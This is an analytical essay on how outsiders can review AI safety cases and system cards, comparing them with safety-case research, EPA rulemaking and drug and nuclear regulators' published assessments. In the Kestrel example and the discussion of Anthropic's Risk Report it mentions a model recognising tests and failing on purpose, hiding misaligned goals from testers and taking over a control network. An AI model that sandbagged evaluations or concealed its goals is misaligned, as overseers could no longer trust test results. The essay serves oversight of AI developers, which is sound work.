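Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) studied published examples and interviewed experts to examine seven claims about assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. Their report for NASA is titled *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. Their verdicts were mostly favourable, according to Winstead's summary in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (2025). They found it easy to substantiate that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, and they saw good support for the claims about allocating responsibility and demonstrating due diligence. They were less sure that assurance cases make certification more efficient, though this might be true once an organisation has experience.

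None of the seven claims is that assurance cases help reviewers find more mistakes. The closest is that assurance cases organise information more effectively, though Rinehart and colleagues cautioned that the rigour these cases often need makes them less accessible. That could be a serious drawback for outsiders, who have less time and training than a company's own engineers. The most general claim, that assurance cases succeed "where suitable", is hard to test because a supporter can always say that a failed one was unsuitable.

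Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that these results come entirely from the existing literature, which contains little systematic research, and from interviewees' accounts of their own experience. An engineer who has spent a year on a safety case may believe that it helped even if it did not. After reviewing the wider literature, Habli and colleagues call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". All three work at the University of York, where researchers did much of the founding work on safety cases, so they have no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

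Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail, since few are public, companies can't easily share data, and most other safety activities have no better evidence behind them. But they want researchers to compare safety cases with rival methods, because a company might find more faults by spending the same money on another month of testing.

### When the writer wants a particular answer

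The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing. Habli and colleagues reject some common criticisms of safety cases but find one of hers credible, the risk of confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to show that the model Kestrel can't take over a control network will tend to look for trials in which it fails. If Kestrel seems to succeed in one trial, she may suspect an error in the scoring program before she accepts the result.

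Reviewers can't easily correct this bias by reading the argument, because it affects what the writer looked for and left out. Greenwell and colleagues list 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for, but exclude wishful thinking because a writer is very unlikely to include it explicitly in a safety argument.

A developer wants to show that its system is safe, even if the safety case starts by presuming that it is unsafe. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) therefore wants people who write safety cases to look for ways in which the system may not be safe. He expects this to help more than new notations or tools.

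BlackBerry QNX reverses the bias by asking its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, which gives those who want to win the argument a reason to look hard for faults. The company says this may not suit anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified. The method's main limit is that it relies on engineers wanting to find faults, and they may not look hard if their bonuses depend on the release.

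A separate critic has less to gain from the release, and the Eurocontrol and Opalinus Clay results suggest appointing more than one critic. If B had been the only reviewer, Greenwell and colleagues would have found 12 distinct faults instead of 31.

Developers could also be required to include evidence against their own claims. Greenwell and colleagues classify ignoring available counter-evidence as a fallacy. Another is treating a lack of counter-evidence as proof of a claim, unless the writer cites a sufficiently exhaustive search. To guard against the second fallacy, a reviewer can require any safety case that reports finding no problem to describe how people looked for one. For example, Kestrel's developer would have to disclose that it searched only the transcripts for signs of test recognition.

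Clymer and colleagues, in one of the first papers on safety cases for advanced AI, suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. They are right about the history, but the ministry may have had good reasons to reject a replacement that don't apply to a risk case used only to test the safety case.

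### Hazards that never reach the argument

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for arriving too late in development and, relatedly, for what comes before the argument. In established practice, engineers first identify hazards (potential sources of harm) and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They remove each hazard if they can and reduce the risk if they can't. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. The safety argument explains and justifies this process, and the engineers revise both as the system changes.

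Engineers record the hazards they have considered in a hazard log. A reviewer who can read the log can look for hazards missing from it. With only the finished argument, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the writer dismissed an unmentioned hazard or nobody thought of it.

The thirteen claims in Kestrel's safety case, for example, all concern deliberate attacks. Suppose an engineer at a waterworks asks Kestrel to write control software, and a bug in it lets untreated water into the supply. This would be an accident, so a critic could check every claim and never come across the danger.

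Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues restrict their analysis to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards the wrong objective, then becomes a hazard only when the expected damage is large enough. In traditional practice it is a hazard from the start, and its severity is a separate estimate that can be wrong or change.

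Feakins and colleagues raise similar doubts about the post for AISI by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, which discusses separate components such as a "pretraining safety case". Decisions at one stage of development affect the others, so a set of sound components may not add up to a safe system. In the whole-airspace case, for example, the writers overlooked the handovers between regions, and both of Greenwell's reviewers caught the mistake. Feakins and colleagues also read the post as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for weak systems, but they think these may matter more as systems become more capable.

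All this is a good reason to ask for the hazard log. Their broader argument is that the reason for borrowing safety cases is their success in older industries, and that this reason disappears if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use. This argument assumes the methods worked, but Habli, who co-wrote both papers, had earlier called the evidence for that weak. Feakins and colleagues' AI example is an illustration, so it can't show whether reviewers would find more mistakes in a safety case of this kind.

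Researchers who work on AI safety cases also disagree about how writing one affects the writer's thinking. Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases made him take seriously failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen once a model is widely used. Ryan Greenblatt expects safety cases to make thinking worse, because researchers would be trying to argue that a model is safe. He would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

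Clymer and Greenblatt could each be right about different writers. A researcher exploring a problem can follow a worrying thought to any conclusion, while a company's staff usually know which answer management hopes for. The two are closer on policy, since both prefer risk reports to safety cases for now. Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have only a small effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones.

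### From errors found to accidents prevented

Finding an error prevents harm only if someone then changes the system or the decision. Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would examine this whole process for aircraft software. It would compare a structured safety case with a log showing that the risk of every hazard is low or tolerable, and with the free-text summary that engineers write under an aviation software standard. The researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to learn whether engineers understood and controlled dangerous failures better. They would then count the safety events caused by software over five years.

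The benefit of a better safety argument might depend on how familiar the system is. Habli and colleagues hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument makes little difference for wheel brakes on a piloted airliner but reduces accidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. If they are right, developers of frontier AI have more to gain from safety cases than most engineers do. But Habli and colleagues expect a study testing these hypotheses to be expensive and are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

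Accident inquiries start from the harm and work backwards. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), for instance, examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Such an inquiry can reconstruct one failure in great detail, but it can't show how often reviewers elsewhere caught a fault in time, because prevented accidents don't lead to inquiries.

Counting accidents doesn't help either when the accidents are the catastrophes that AI safety cases cover. Suppose ten developers each release one model a year for ten years, and every model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, which is a thousand times the limit in Kestrel's case. There is still about a 99 per cent chance that none of the hundred models causes a catastrophe in its first year. A clean record would therefore be almost as likely with bad safety cases as with good ones.

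To find out much sooner whether reviewers catch errors, researchers could plant known mistakes in an AI safety case and give it to people who don't know where the mistakes are. For now, the best direct support for the proponents' premise comes from a study in which two readers found faults in all three safety cases they reviewed. Greenwell and colleagues, who ran the study, did not examine whether correcting those faults would have made anyone safer.

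## Length, complexity and slanted drafting

Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers found 45 faults by reading between 2 and 22 pages of each safety case. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At that length, a developer can publish all its reasons and still be practically impossible to challenge, because few critics have time to find the step that matters.

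Some of the length is unavoidable. According to kingjinsight's *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*, the card covers nine areas of risk and capability, each with its own test methods, outside checks, transcripts of failures and comparisons with two other models. A critic who suspects that the testers used poor tools needs this detail. Other pages mainly protect the writer from complaints. A writer can also word a document of any length so that readers overlook the weakest step in the argument. Cutting pages can reduce defensive padding, but it can also remove evidence that critics need, and it doesn't fix slanted wording.

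### Information capture

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner studied how defensive padding builds up and whom it benefits. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes "information capture", in which a party gains control of a regulatory decision through excessive information, whether or not it means to. Her main subject is rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where the process runs roughly like this:

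1. Anyone can send the EPA unlimited material about a proposed rule. The agency must consider it all, and the senders pay nothing for the time this takes.
2. Companies that might sue later must first raise their specific objections with the agency, so they send everything they have.
3. The agency fears losing in court. Judges have rejected rules for explaining too little, but Wagner found no case in which they rejected one for being too long or too technical. The agency therefore answers every point in detail, which she calls "defensive overkill".
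4. Following the dispute gets more expensive, and public interest groups find it harder to show their donors what is at stake. Some drop out, which leaves the companies unopposed.

Appeal courts avoid much of this by limiting the pages, margins and even font size of legal briefs, so the lawyers have to pick out what matters.

Wagner's main example is a mid-1990s EPA rule on toxic vapours from chemical storage tanks. The rule required tightly sealed lids on most tanks and, to catch worn seals, a yearly visual check by a company employee. The EPA could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector instead. The company had 45 days to repair a leak and could give itself two 30-day extensions. The inspection records stayed at the plant.

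Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the tanks, along with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The final rule, which also covered other equipment, dealt with more than 100 disputed issues in 223 pages and over 195,000 words. Wagner found no explanation in it for the lenient inspections, and no sign that anyone had objected to them. She guesses that the smaller groups couldn't keep up. That seems likely, but they may have noticed the provision and chosen to contest other issues instead.

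AI developers differ in that no one has to read a system card before the developer can act. But they also do only the writing and leave the work of reading to others. A developer can expect more blame for omitting a risk than for mentioning it deep in a long document, so it has a reason to keep adding pages.

### Document lengths and a reading budget

Anthropic's system cards grew quickly for several months. The page counts below for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) and *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026). The count for Opus 4.8 comes from *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), and the one for Fable 5.1 comes from *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a later post on thezvi's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

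For comparison, the table includes US environmental impact statements, which federal agencies write before major projects. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees environmental reviews, gives figures for 656 of them in *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020).

| Document | Pages |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 system card, November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | 212 |
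| Anthropic's first Risk Report, 2026 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 system card, April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 system card, May 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, September 2026 | Over 200 |
| Final US impact statement, median | 447, without appendices |
| Appendices to a final US impact statement, median | 423 |
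| Final impact statement from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, median of 17 | 368, without appendices |

The AI documents all come from one company, so they aren't evidence of how much other developers publish. The nuclear statements concern environmental effects and don't include the engineering argument for a plant's safety.

We can convert these lengths into working days for a critic by assuming that she works eight hours a day and reads 20 pages an hour straight through, or 6 pages an hour when she checks each claim against its evidence and the previous card. Both reading speeds are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

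A reviewer needs about 12 hours to read the Opus 4.8 card and 41 hours, or five working days, to check it. Anthropic published the card on the day it released the model, so she could not object beforehand. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out twelve days later and takes another 53 hours to check. One person working full time could just about keep up with one company, but she would need a second reader to catch what she missed, which would double the work.

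An impact statement of median length with appendices of median length comes to 870 pages, which would take her 145 hours, or 18 working days, to read. But she would have a much better chance of influencing the decision. The Council on Environmental Quality (2018) found that agencies took an average of 4.5 years from announcing a review to making the decision, with about a tenth of that time falling between the final statement and the decision. That leaves her more than five months, and the draft comes out well before the final statement.

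For a critic who wants to affect a release, a document's publication date can matter more than its length. Publishing the Opus 4.8 card a week before the release would have helped such a critic more than cutting a hundred pages from it.

### How drafting can hide a weak step

A writer can slant a document without writing anything false, and often without meaning to. The examples below from Anthropic's documents show where a reader should look for slant. They are not evidence of an intention to mislead.

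A safety case's conclusion can depend heavily on a definition. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that could consistently motivate it towards catastrophic sabotage across a wide range of ordinary use. thezvi objects that a model might cause harm only in particular situations, or without regarding what it does as sabotage. If he is right, the model could be dangerous even if Anthropic's claim is true.

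Anthropic supports the claim with four others:

- its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce such goals;
- its tests found no evidence of them;
- the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests;
- the model has limited ability to reason out of sight and to act on its own.

thezvi concludes that the argument mostly depends on the last two claims, about the model's limited abilities, and that it will get weaker as models improve. He could show this in a 104-page document because Anthropic had stated the claims separately.

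A single word can change the scope of a commitment. Four days after its first corrections to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic (2026) changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a commitment about models more capable than Opus 4.5. It listed the change openly and explained that this restored the original wording. A reader would still need to know which models count as "frontier", and might easily miss that question in a list that also includes a correction of 0.1 percentage points to a test score.

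Baselines need the same care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic harm from alignment risks from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It stated the change and the reason in the summary, as a developer should. But anyone relying on the Opus 5 comparison now has to work out whether the old rating of Fable 5 still holds. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is more helpful because it gives both an absolute rating and a comparison, describing the alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

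Leaving a subject out is harder to detect than slanting it. thezvi noticed that Anthropic's Risk Report had no sections on persuasion, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google still treat cyberattacks as a main threat. He proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section, where a sentence or two might be enough to explain some omissions.

The following invented passage about Kestrel combines several of these problems:

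> Across 3,000 trials on realistic networks, testers recorded no successful attack with Kestrel's help. The model performs in line with others already on the market. While no evaluation can be exhaustive, we see no evidence of meaningful risk. Appendix F describes the methods.

With the same facts, the developer could have written:

> In 3,000 trials, no tester took control of a network with Kestrel's help. In 140 of them, the tester got into the network but ran out of time. We used only 30 networks, so the results may not hold for others. In a separate test, Kestrel found 14 of 40 software flaws. Our previous model found 6, and a competitor's found 15. The weakest step in our argument is the assumption, for which we have little evidence, that Kestrel did not recognise the tests and fail on purpose.

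The first version hides the 140 break-ins by defining a "successful attack" as complete control. Comparing Kestrel with the competitor is flattering because it hides how much Kestrel improved on its predecessor. The hedge about evaluations would fit any test of any model, so readers learn nothing from it about this one. The number of networks is in the appendix.

A reader can look for such problems with a short list of questions:

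1. What would have to be true for the conclusion to follow, and which of those things has no evidence next to it?
2. Do the key terms mean the same in the conclusion as in the description of the tests?
3. Has anyone shown that the baseline is safe, and how does the model compare with its predecessor?
4. Does each hedge identify a particular doubt and what would follow if it were right?
5. Which risks appear in the developer's earlier reports, or in a competitor's, but not here?
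6. Which old passages has the developer reused for a more capable model, and are they still true?

### Remedies and their side effects

**A one-page summary of claims**, with a link from each claim to its evidence, would let critics start with the argument and read only the pages they need. The thirteen claims in Kestrel's case would fit on one page. But a developer could list only C1 to C4 and leave out C5, the forecast of how many attacks there will be. A good rule would require the summary to include every claim that rests on judgement. A developer can also put bad news first, as Anthropic did when it used the summary of the Opus 4.8 card to flag what it called the "most concerning" trend in the model's training.

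**A list of changes** saves time for people who read every card, and thezvi especially appreciated the comparisons in Anthropic's Risk Report. A raw comparison of two texts is much less useful. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded 251 modified sentences in one update, including many corrections to spacing, punctuation and page layout. The developer should instead list the claims that have changed and explain why. Even a good list draws attention away from the rest of the document. With the Fable 5 card, thezvi skipped over what had not changed much, as most busy readers would. Such readers could miss that a claim, such as that a model can't deceive its testers, has become less true even though its wording hasn't changed.

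**Page limits** have a mixed record in the United States. Older federal rules required impact statements to be ["analytic rather than encyclopedic"], with a text normally under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex proposals. In 2018, about 19 per cent of statements had a text of 150 pages or fewer and 51 per cent had one of 300 or fewer, according to a Council on Environmental Quality count that excluded supporting material such as covers and contents lists. The limits didn't apply to appendices, which averaged 1,042 pages from 2013 to 2018, partly because some agencies put public comments and their replies there.

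Congress wrote page limits into law in 2023. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, found that statements on energy technologies have become modestly shorter since then, though 35 per cent still exceed 300 pages. It didn't analyse the documents' quality or their appendices, so it can't rule out that agencies moved some material into the appendices instead of cutting it. A page limit on the main argument of an AI safety case makes sense if the developer must state every claim there and use appendices only for evidence.

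**Machine-readable arguments** would store each claim, its evidence and its dependencies in a form that software can search. A critic who disproved one claim could immediately see which other claims depended on it. But software could still miss a double meaning, as in Graydon's Desert Bank example, and a neatly organised file might make a weak argument look more rigorous than it is.

**Language models as readers** could make the hours in the reading budget much less of an obstacle. The post on Fable 5.1 advises confused readers to ask Fable, Opus or Sol, and the first two are Anthropic's own models. Serious critics would do better to use models from more than one company, ask for the exact passages behind each answer, and check them. Developers may also write even longer documents once they expect models to read them, which would put people without such tools at a greater disadvantage.

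Wagner suggests recruiting readers who have a reason to search hard. The maker of a cleaner product could ask the EPA to regulate a competitor's product more strictly, and the two companies would argue over the facts at a hearing. She expects some exaggeration but thinks the hearing would help expose it. Rival AI developers have the expertise to read each other's safety cases, but they may avoid attacking an argument they want to use themselves.

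**Requiring the developer to name the three weakest steps** in its safety case deals most directly with slanted drafting. For Kestrel, honest choices would be the forecast of 100 attacks a year (C5), the estimate of how many successful attacks would be deadly (C6), and the assumption that the model didn't fail on purpose. A developer could comply by naming three harmless weaknesses instead. This would be harder if whoever writes the dissent report chose the steps and the developer had to publish that choice unchanged.

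## What drug and nuclear regulators publish about their decisions

A developer that writes the only public account of its decision also chooses what to leave out. Drug companies and nuclear operators have less control over the public record, because a regulator examines their evidence and can publish its own account. In a public assessment report, a regulator explains what it reviewed, what it concluded and why. The companies' files contain trade secrets, so regulators have had to find ways to explain their decisions without publishing everything they read.

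### European assessment reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines that companies want to sell throughout the European Union. A committee of experts studies each application, and EMA then publishes a European public assessment report, or EPAR. The legal basis is Article 13(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), which requires the agency to "immediately" publish the committee's assessment report, the reasons for its opinion, and a summary that the public can understand. A draft European Union regulation would replace this law, so the article number may change.

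EMA must publish the report "after deletion of any information of a commercially confidential nature". EUPATI's *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*, a training page for patients, quotes this wording from the article. The company can argue for a deletion, but EMA publishes the final version under its own name.

In its replies to comments on its draft rules on deletion, EMA maintained that it could clearly separate a "general description" from "details". In an invented example, a report might disclose that a company sterilises its drug with heat and that the committee found the method adequate, but leave out the temperature and timing. A critic could then question the choice of heat but not whether the heating lasted long enough. EMA also promised to keep generic drug makers' manufacturing methods as confidential as those of the original makers. Fixing such rules in advance makes it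 harder for a company to win a special exemption for an embarrassing passage.

The article refers to reasons "in favour of granting authorisation", but EUPATI explains that an EPAR is also published when an application fails. Refusals show where the committee sets its standard, and a written account of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation would have shown where OpenAI sets its standard.

Even when the agency publishes an EPAR immediately, the application it describes has already succeeded or failed. An outsider who finds a mistake in the report can press the agency to look again, but by then patients may be taking the drug.

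### American review packages and rejection letters

After approving a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts a package of documents that includes reviews by its medical and statistical staff. Readers can compare what different reviewers wrote about the same trial, whereas a European public assessment report (EPAR) presents one committee's assessment.

Until 2025 the FDA published much less about the drugs it turned down. When it decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" with its analysis of the data and a list of the deficiencies. On 10 July 2025 the agency put more than 200 of these letters in a public database and called this "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, pointed out that most of them were already in the approval packages. But Goodwin's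 *FDA's Push for Radical Transparency* (2025) found several letters about supplements, which are applications to change a drug already on the market, that had not been public before. These were new because the FDA had not posted the approval packages for supplements consistently.

All the July letters concerned products that the FDA later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). One of the agency's aims was to stop companies from misrepresenting its reasons (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025, *FDA Publishes Over 200 Complete Response Letters in Bid for Transparency*), which makes the selection odd. When a drug never reaches the market, no approval package ever appears to contradict the company, so it can misrepresent the FDA's reasons for longest.

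The FDA closed much of this gap on 4 September 2025, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. FDA officials promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters* describes the new policy, under which the agency will release letters about abandoned applications in batches and redact confidential commercial information from all letters.

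When the FDA releases its objections promptly, critics can read them while the company is still deciding whether to resubmit its application. If the drug is later approved, they can check whether the company fixed each deficiency or the FDA stopped requiring a fix.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The best evidence that outsiders can use a regulator's files to find errors comes from psychiatry. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published about them. The team searched for a journal article matching each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

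The FDA's files make a good yardstick because the agency receives a company's plan for judging a trial before it receives the results. A company must register a trial with the FDA if it intends to use the results to support an application, and the protocol must specify how the company will measure and analyse success. Afterwards the company has to report the result by that method and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The company therefore can't drop a failed trial from the file or switch to a more flattering measure.

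The journals did not have to follow the same rules. The table shows what happened to the trials, sorted by the FDA's verdict. "Questionable" trials were neither positive nor clearly negative. For example, a drug might have missed its main target but done well on several lesser ones.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
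|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who relied on the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94 per cent) appeared to be positive, but the FDA's files contained 74 trials, 38 of which (51 per cent) were positive.

The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA each presented a favourable result as if it were the trial's main outcome. Nine left out the disappointing main outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was also about a third too high in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the full FDA data.

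Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They also took the FDA's verdicts as correct, so the errors they found were in the public claims of companies and researchers. The study is therefore not evidence that outsiders can catch a regulator's own mistakes.

Access to the files was also slow and uneven. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the FDA's website, but for the eight older ones, Turner's team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Prozac, the oldest drug in the study, had been on the market for twenty years when the article appeared.

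A follow-up suggests that reporting has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs by the follow-up's count). The exaggeration of the drugs' effect had also halved. New rules introduced between the two groups of drugs required companies to register trials publicly and report results, so the improvement can't be attributed to the FDA's reviews alone. It could also be partly chance, because the newer group had only four drugs.

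### The split over aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is a harder case because the disputed reasoning was the regulator's. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical large trials after an independent analysis indicated that they would probably fail. With more data, one trial, EMERGE, looked positive, while the other, ENGAGE, still looked like a failure. FDA staff and Biogen worked through the data together for a year before Biogen applied for approval.

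On 6 November 2020 the FDA put the application to a committee of outside experts. It had already posted the background papers online, including a critical review by one of its own statisticians, Tristan Massie. The review had no slot of its own on the agenda, but the experts had read it and repeatedly returned to it, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*.

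Massie's main objection concerned a change partway through EMERGE, when Biogen raised the maximum dose for patients with a particular gene variant. Biogen credited the higher dose with the trial's success, but Massie found that patients in the high-dose group declined at much the same rate before and after the change. The placebo group declined more after it, by 1.75 points on a dementia scale compared with 1.51 before. The benefit claimed for the drug was only about 0.40 points. The 0.24-point shift in the placebo group can't simply be subtracted from that benefit, because the two figures come from different comparisons, but a random shift of that size is large enough to matter.

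None of the eleven experts recommended approval. At this stage, publication let outsiders see a specific weak step in the argument before the decision and gave them a place to object, as proponents of safety cases hope it will.

The FDA considered aducanumab for ordinary approval for nine months. After an internal council responded unfavourably in April 2021, the agency took three weeks to switch to an argument for "accelerated approval", which allows a company to show an effect on a stand-in for the patient's health. The stand-in was amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The drug clears the plaques, and the FDA concluded that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

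In the terms of a safety case, this is a substitution, and the doubtful step is the assumption that clearing plaques predicts slower decline. The outside experts had no chance to examine that assumption. RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease* reported that Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, had told them in November that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". They spent the day criticizing a different argument, which the FDA later dropped.

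About two weeks after the approval, the agency released 83 pages of internal memos. Patrizia Cavazzoni, its top drug-evaluation official, said it did so because of the "fierce public debate" over the drug, according to The Hospitalist. The memos show that Massie and the head of the biostatistics office, Sylvia Collins, opposed approval, while every other office that reviewed the application supported it. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported that Peter Stein, who directed the Office of New Drugs, had written a reply to Massie's argument about the placebo group. Outsiders could read an objection, the official answer and the names of the people on each side. OpenAI's dissent reports would offer this only if the company published them.

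Comparing documents also revealed disagreements that a single summary would have obscured. In the memorandum supporting approval, Dunn (2021) treated statistically significant results on all three of EMERGE's ranked secondary measures as evidence for the drug. Massie had argued that those results didn't count as significant. Under Biogen's own analysis plan, they could count only if the low dose also beat the placebo, and it had not.

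The release left out material that critics wanted to examine. BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA had omitted the full statistical review and had relied on an unpublished analysis of six other drugs to connect plaque removal with patients' health. The memos did disclose that this connection was weaker in data on individual patients than in group averages. BioCentury's *FDA's rationale for amyloid surrogate endpoint sure to spark controversy* (2021) criticized "logic jumps" in the agency's reasoning. The full statistical review came out later, and the headline of Endpoints News' article about it, *'Biased and misleading'*, indicates the review's tone.

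Publication had some effect on the agency's conduct but none on the approval. The FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document for the November meeting, and Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, cited it as evidence that officials had grown too close to the company. The group's complaints led the FDA to review its own conduct. The reviewers found that the document leaned towards approval, and that a joint document had been inappropriate when the agency's staff disagreed so much. The statisticians had received a draft only two or three days before their comments were due.

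The public learned most of this only in December 2022, when *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, disclosed the findings of an internal review that the FDA had not released. Congressional staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages over 18 months and counted at least 66 calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and Biogen that had no official record. A rule that requires regulators to publish their files would not reveal unrecorded conversations like these.

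In July 2021, after further criticism, the FDA narrowed the drug's label from everyone with Alzheimer's to patients at an early stage, the group Biogen had studied. In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in approved studies. The published reviews gave critics material for these disputes, but the drug also drew attention because it cost $56,000 a year and three of the outside experts had publicly resigned.

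### British nuclear assessments

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, publishes project assessment reports. ONR's *Project Assessment Reports* defines one as "a document that presents the case in support of a regulatory decision." This is the regulator's case for its own decision. The operator's safety case is a separate document, and a reader who has only the ONR report gets the regulator's summary of the operator's argument.

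The reports on Sizewell C, a planned power station on the east coast of England, show how much such a summary can cover. ONR's *Sizewell C nuclear site licence proportionate reassessment reports* (2024) includes the full report on the licence application and five supplementary ones. Two of these cover hazards arising inside and outside the plant, and the other three cover the company's organisational capability, its rights over the site, and its compliance with licence conditions. ONR also lists a dozen specialist assessments, from electrical engineering to security, including one of how the company planned to deliver its safety case.

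The list of titles alone is useful to a critic, who can compare it with her own list of things that might go wrong. A list like this for Kestrel, the imaginary AI model, would have had no entry for accidents, so she would quickly have found that gap in its safety case. She would still need the reports to judge whether the specialists had done good work on the subjects they covered.

Some project assessment reports become public only when somebody requests them. In November 2025, ONR's *Project Assessment Report request* (2025) released one in response to a freedom of information request, and the report's reference number suggests that it dates from 2019. ONR removed names, job titles and contact details as personal data. Without the job titles, readers can't tell whether a specialist or a manager made a particular judgement. This kind of information can be important, since the most informative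 fact in the aducanumab memos was that the objections came from the statisticians. In ONR's favour, inspectors may write more frankly if strangers can't look them up.

ONR also publishes executive summaries of its inspection records, from which outsiders can learn something about how a site performs after the regulator has granted permission. It can also assess a reactor design early, through the voluntary "Generic Design Assessment". ONR and the Environment Agency developed this process after a government request in 2006, according to ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment*. A flaw found at the design stage is cheaper to fix than one found after construction has begun, and the company has less reason to defend it.

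### What depends on having read the full file

AI developers could copy parts of these systems without waiting for a regulator or involving anyone else outside the company. They could explain why they rejected a model, publish internal objections with the replies, and announce a general rule on what they will redact from a safety case.

A critic can't tell from a published report alone whether it is complete. Turner and colleagues could identify 23 unpublished trials because the companies had registered them with the FDA before anyone knew the results. Suppose Kestrel's developer ran five series of trials and published only the one in which every attack failed. Every line of the report could be accurate, and a critic still couldn't learn from it that the other four existed. Posting test plans in advance would help, but the critic would have to trust that the developer had posted all of them.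 A regulator with the power to demand the company's records could check whether it had.

The same goes for raw data. Massie could recalculate the decline in EMERGE's placebo group because the FDA held the trial's results. Outsiders who read his review could assess his reasoning, but they relied on him for the numbers. Usually only the developer has both the transcripts and the scores behind a system card, so the card's readers are in roughly the same position as doctors were when they had only the journals.

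Redactions are also hard for outsiders to dispute. If a developer blacks out the list of tools its testers used, citing security, a critic can't know whether the list would help an attacker or reveal that the tools were poor. Someone who has read the unredacted passage can tell her which, or at least confirm that the redaction doesn't change the conclusion.

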